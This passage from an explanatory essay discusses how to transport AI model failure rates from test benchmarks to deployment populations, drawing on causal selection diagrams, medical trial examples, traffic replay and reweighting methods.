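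In the homeopathy case, an analyst who believes that the remedy is inert can simply delete the arrow from treatment to outcome, and the rate with treatment then equals the known rate without it. A constant ratio requires an assumption about how causes combine, which a missing arrow does not supply. *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (Cinelli and Pearl, 2020) shows how to add one.

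They borrow an example from Huitfeldt, an imaginary trial of Russian roulette in Los Angeles. Of those who play, 17.5% die during the trial, compared with 1% of those who don't. In New York, 5% of people die over the same period without playing. Multiplying 5% by the Los Angeles ratio gives 87.5%, which is absurd. The game kills one in six of the people who would otherwise have survived, so the correct answer is

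5% + 95% / 6 = 20.8%.

A diagram with a selection node at death yields no transport formula. Cinelli and Pearl get the answer by splitting death into two independent causes, poor health and bad luck in the game, and assuming that either is enough to kill. Only poor health has a selection node. Because of how the two causes combine, the game kills the same share of would-be survivors in each population.

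The same approach works for the tax models. Let g be the share of the older model's failures that the new model fixes, and h the share of the older model's successes that it turns into failures. Then

new rate = (1 − g) × old rate + h × (1 − old rate).

Let g be the new model's failure rate on questions the older model fails, and h its failure rate on questions the older model answers correctly. If g and h are the same in the test and at the firm, the evaluator needs only the older model's failure rate from the firm. Suppose that rate is 4%, and that in the test the older model fails on 10% of the questions and the new one on 5%. If the new model adds no failures of its own, h is zero, g is one half, and its failure rate at the firm is 2%. But the same test rates could arise if the new model fixes every old failure and fails on 5.6% of the questions the older model answered correctly. Its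 failure rate at the firm would then be 5.3%, higher than the older model's.

Medical researchers can't both treat and not treat the same patient, so they are often left with such a range. An evaluator can run both models on the same questions. If the new model fails on 40 of the older model's 100 failures and on 10 of its 900 successes, the prediction is

0.4 × 4% + (10 / 900) × 96% = 2.7%.

Cinelli and Pearl tested the idea on trials of vitamin A supplements for children in Indonesia. In Aceh, 1.06% of children died without supplements and 0.78% with them. In West Java, 4.6% died without them. Assuming that the vitamin prevents the same share of deaths in both places and causes none, Cinelli and Pearl predicted that 3.3% of the treated children in West Java would die. The actual figure was 3.2%. Subtracting Aceh's difference of 0.28 percentage points from West Java's 4.6% would have given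 4.3%.

They also describe when the assumption would fail. Vitamin A prevents a smaller share of deaths where many children die of causes it can't affect. The assumption could fail for the tax models too. Suppose half of the older model's failures in the test are arithmetic mistakes, which the new model never makes, and the other half happen because users leave out facts, which makes the new model fail too. If missing facts cause three-quarters of the older model's failures at the firm, the new model's failure rate there is three-quarters of the older model's rate, or 3%.

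The 2% answer is therefore right if the new model adds no failures and fixes half of the old ones at the firm, as it did in the test. An evaluator can look for violations by comparing g and h across types of question. With trials from two populations, researchers can solve for both shares without pairing individual results, and an impossible value, such as a negative share, would show that the shares are not constant. Huitfeldt and colleagues are right that a diagram alone does not show this kind of stability, but anyone who predicts 2% is assuming the same two conditions, even if they don't state them.

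### Does open-ended use have a target population?

A transport formula also needs the target's mix of requests. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, doubt that evaluators can justify any particular mix for open-ended chatbot use. What people type next depends on their own choices, the model's replies, the interface and the work they are doing, and past conversations don't determine how these will change. Evaluators can easily write down a probability distribution over possible inputs without being able to justify it. Without a justified link between tested and future inputs, a benchmark average can't guarantee how the model will perform in use.

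Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require explicit boundaries on tasks, users, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, along with evidence that connects the tests to those boundaries. An accounting firm that uses the tax model only for existing clients' personal returns can count last year's questions and expect a similar mix this year, unless the tax law changes. The drawback is that many people choose a general-purpose assistant because it will attempt anything.

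For uses without such limits, Mukundan and colleagues recommend testing scenarios and analyzing a range of plausible environments, though this supports narrower claims. The tax model fails on 1% of routine questions and 20% of unusual ones. If the firm knows only that between 40% and 70% of its questions will be unusual, the failure rate will be between 8.6% and 14.3%. This calculation doesn't require a single target distribution, but the evaluator still needs a reason to believe that the two failure rates carry over to the firm's questions.

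The objection applies to any forecast of a failure rate, including one based on last month's traffic. Selection diagrams are less vulnerable to it than a single benchmark score because they separate the failure rate for each kind of input from how often that input occurs. If the mix of inputs changes unexpectedly, the evaluator can update the frequencies and keep the failure rates, but will have no failure rate for a kind of input that nobody thought to test.

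### Why not sample real traffic?

An evaluator with a random sample of the target's inputs can run the new model on them and count the failures, without defining categories or weights. OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT, which used such replays, correctly predicted the direction of most large changes in disallowed content. When recent traffic is available, replaying it is usually better than reweighting a benchmark, because the full input is s-admissible no matter who the users are.

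Replays still rely on conversations that the older model shaped and on software that matches the product's. Waiting for release and counting failures in the firm's logs avoids both problems, but the new model's failure rate would look too low if a router sent it only easy questions.

Access is a bigger problem, because companies seldom share private conversations with outside evaluators, and a new product has no conversations to share. Existing traffic can also give the wrong failure rate for a product that is about to reach new people. Suppose students send 5% of a chatbot's messages, and a model fails on 3% of students' messages and 1% of everyone else's. Replaying current traffic gives a failure rate of 1.1%. If a free student plan then raises the students' share to 40%, reweighting the replay to match gives 1.8%.

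Even 1.8% may be wrong, because today's students chose to pay for the product and may write clearer prompts than those who will join for free. If the model fails on 6% of the newcomers' messages, and newcomers soon outnumber the original students so much that the rate for all students is also about 6%, the overall rate is 3.0%. The current logs contain no newcomers, so they can't be used to check this. The company has to choose between putting a selection node at the full input and letting a random sample of students try the free plan first. A trial is more reliable, but it exposes people to the failures that the evaluator wants to predict.

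### Doing the adjustment without a graph

Many statisticians and epidemiologists skip the diagram and work with potential outcomes, the results each person would have under each treatment. The weighting methods that Elizabeth Stuart and Stephen Cole developed for trials belong to this tradition, as do the doubly robust estimators of Dahabreh and colleagues.

Huitfeldt and colleagues explain that the weights depend on which users the evaluator wants to know about. Suppose a developer invites 1,000 novices and 1,000 experts to try a model early, and 200 novices and 500 experts accept. Everyone makes the same number of requests, and the model fails on 10% of novices' requests and 2% of experts'.

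| Population of interest | Weight for a novice | Weight for an expert | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who accepted | 1 | 1 | 4.3% |
| Everyone invited | 5 | 2 | 6.0% |
| The people who declined | 4 | 1 | 6.9% |

In the second row, each weight is 1 divided by the probability of accepting. In the third row, each weight is the odds of declining, the same kind of weight you get from a classifier that separates test prompts from target prompts. Both corrections assume that novices who accepted resemble novices who declined, and likewise for experts.

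For variables that the model doesn't affect, these methods and selection diagrams give the same formula, so they differ in how an analyst chooses the variables. Huitfeldt and colleagues have doubts about selection diagrams, but describe them as the only published formal framework they know of for deciding which variables such an adjustment needs. Without a diagram, the developer may not notice, for example, that novices with urgent problems might be more likely to accept the invitation.

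Diagrams also cover variables that the treatment changes. This may seem like a minor advantage in medicine, where Huitfeldt and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no published example with a convincing argument that an effect was transportable only by adjusting for such variables. The situation is common for AI systems, because conversations and agents' sessions contain many of these variables. An evaluator who wants the failure rate for single replies, and knows which groups matter, can skip the diagram and use the weights in the table, but those weights aren't enough for conversations and agents.
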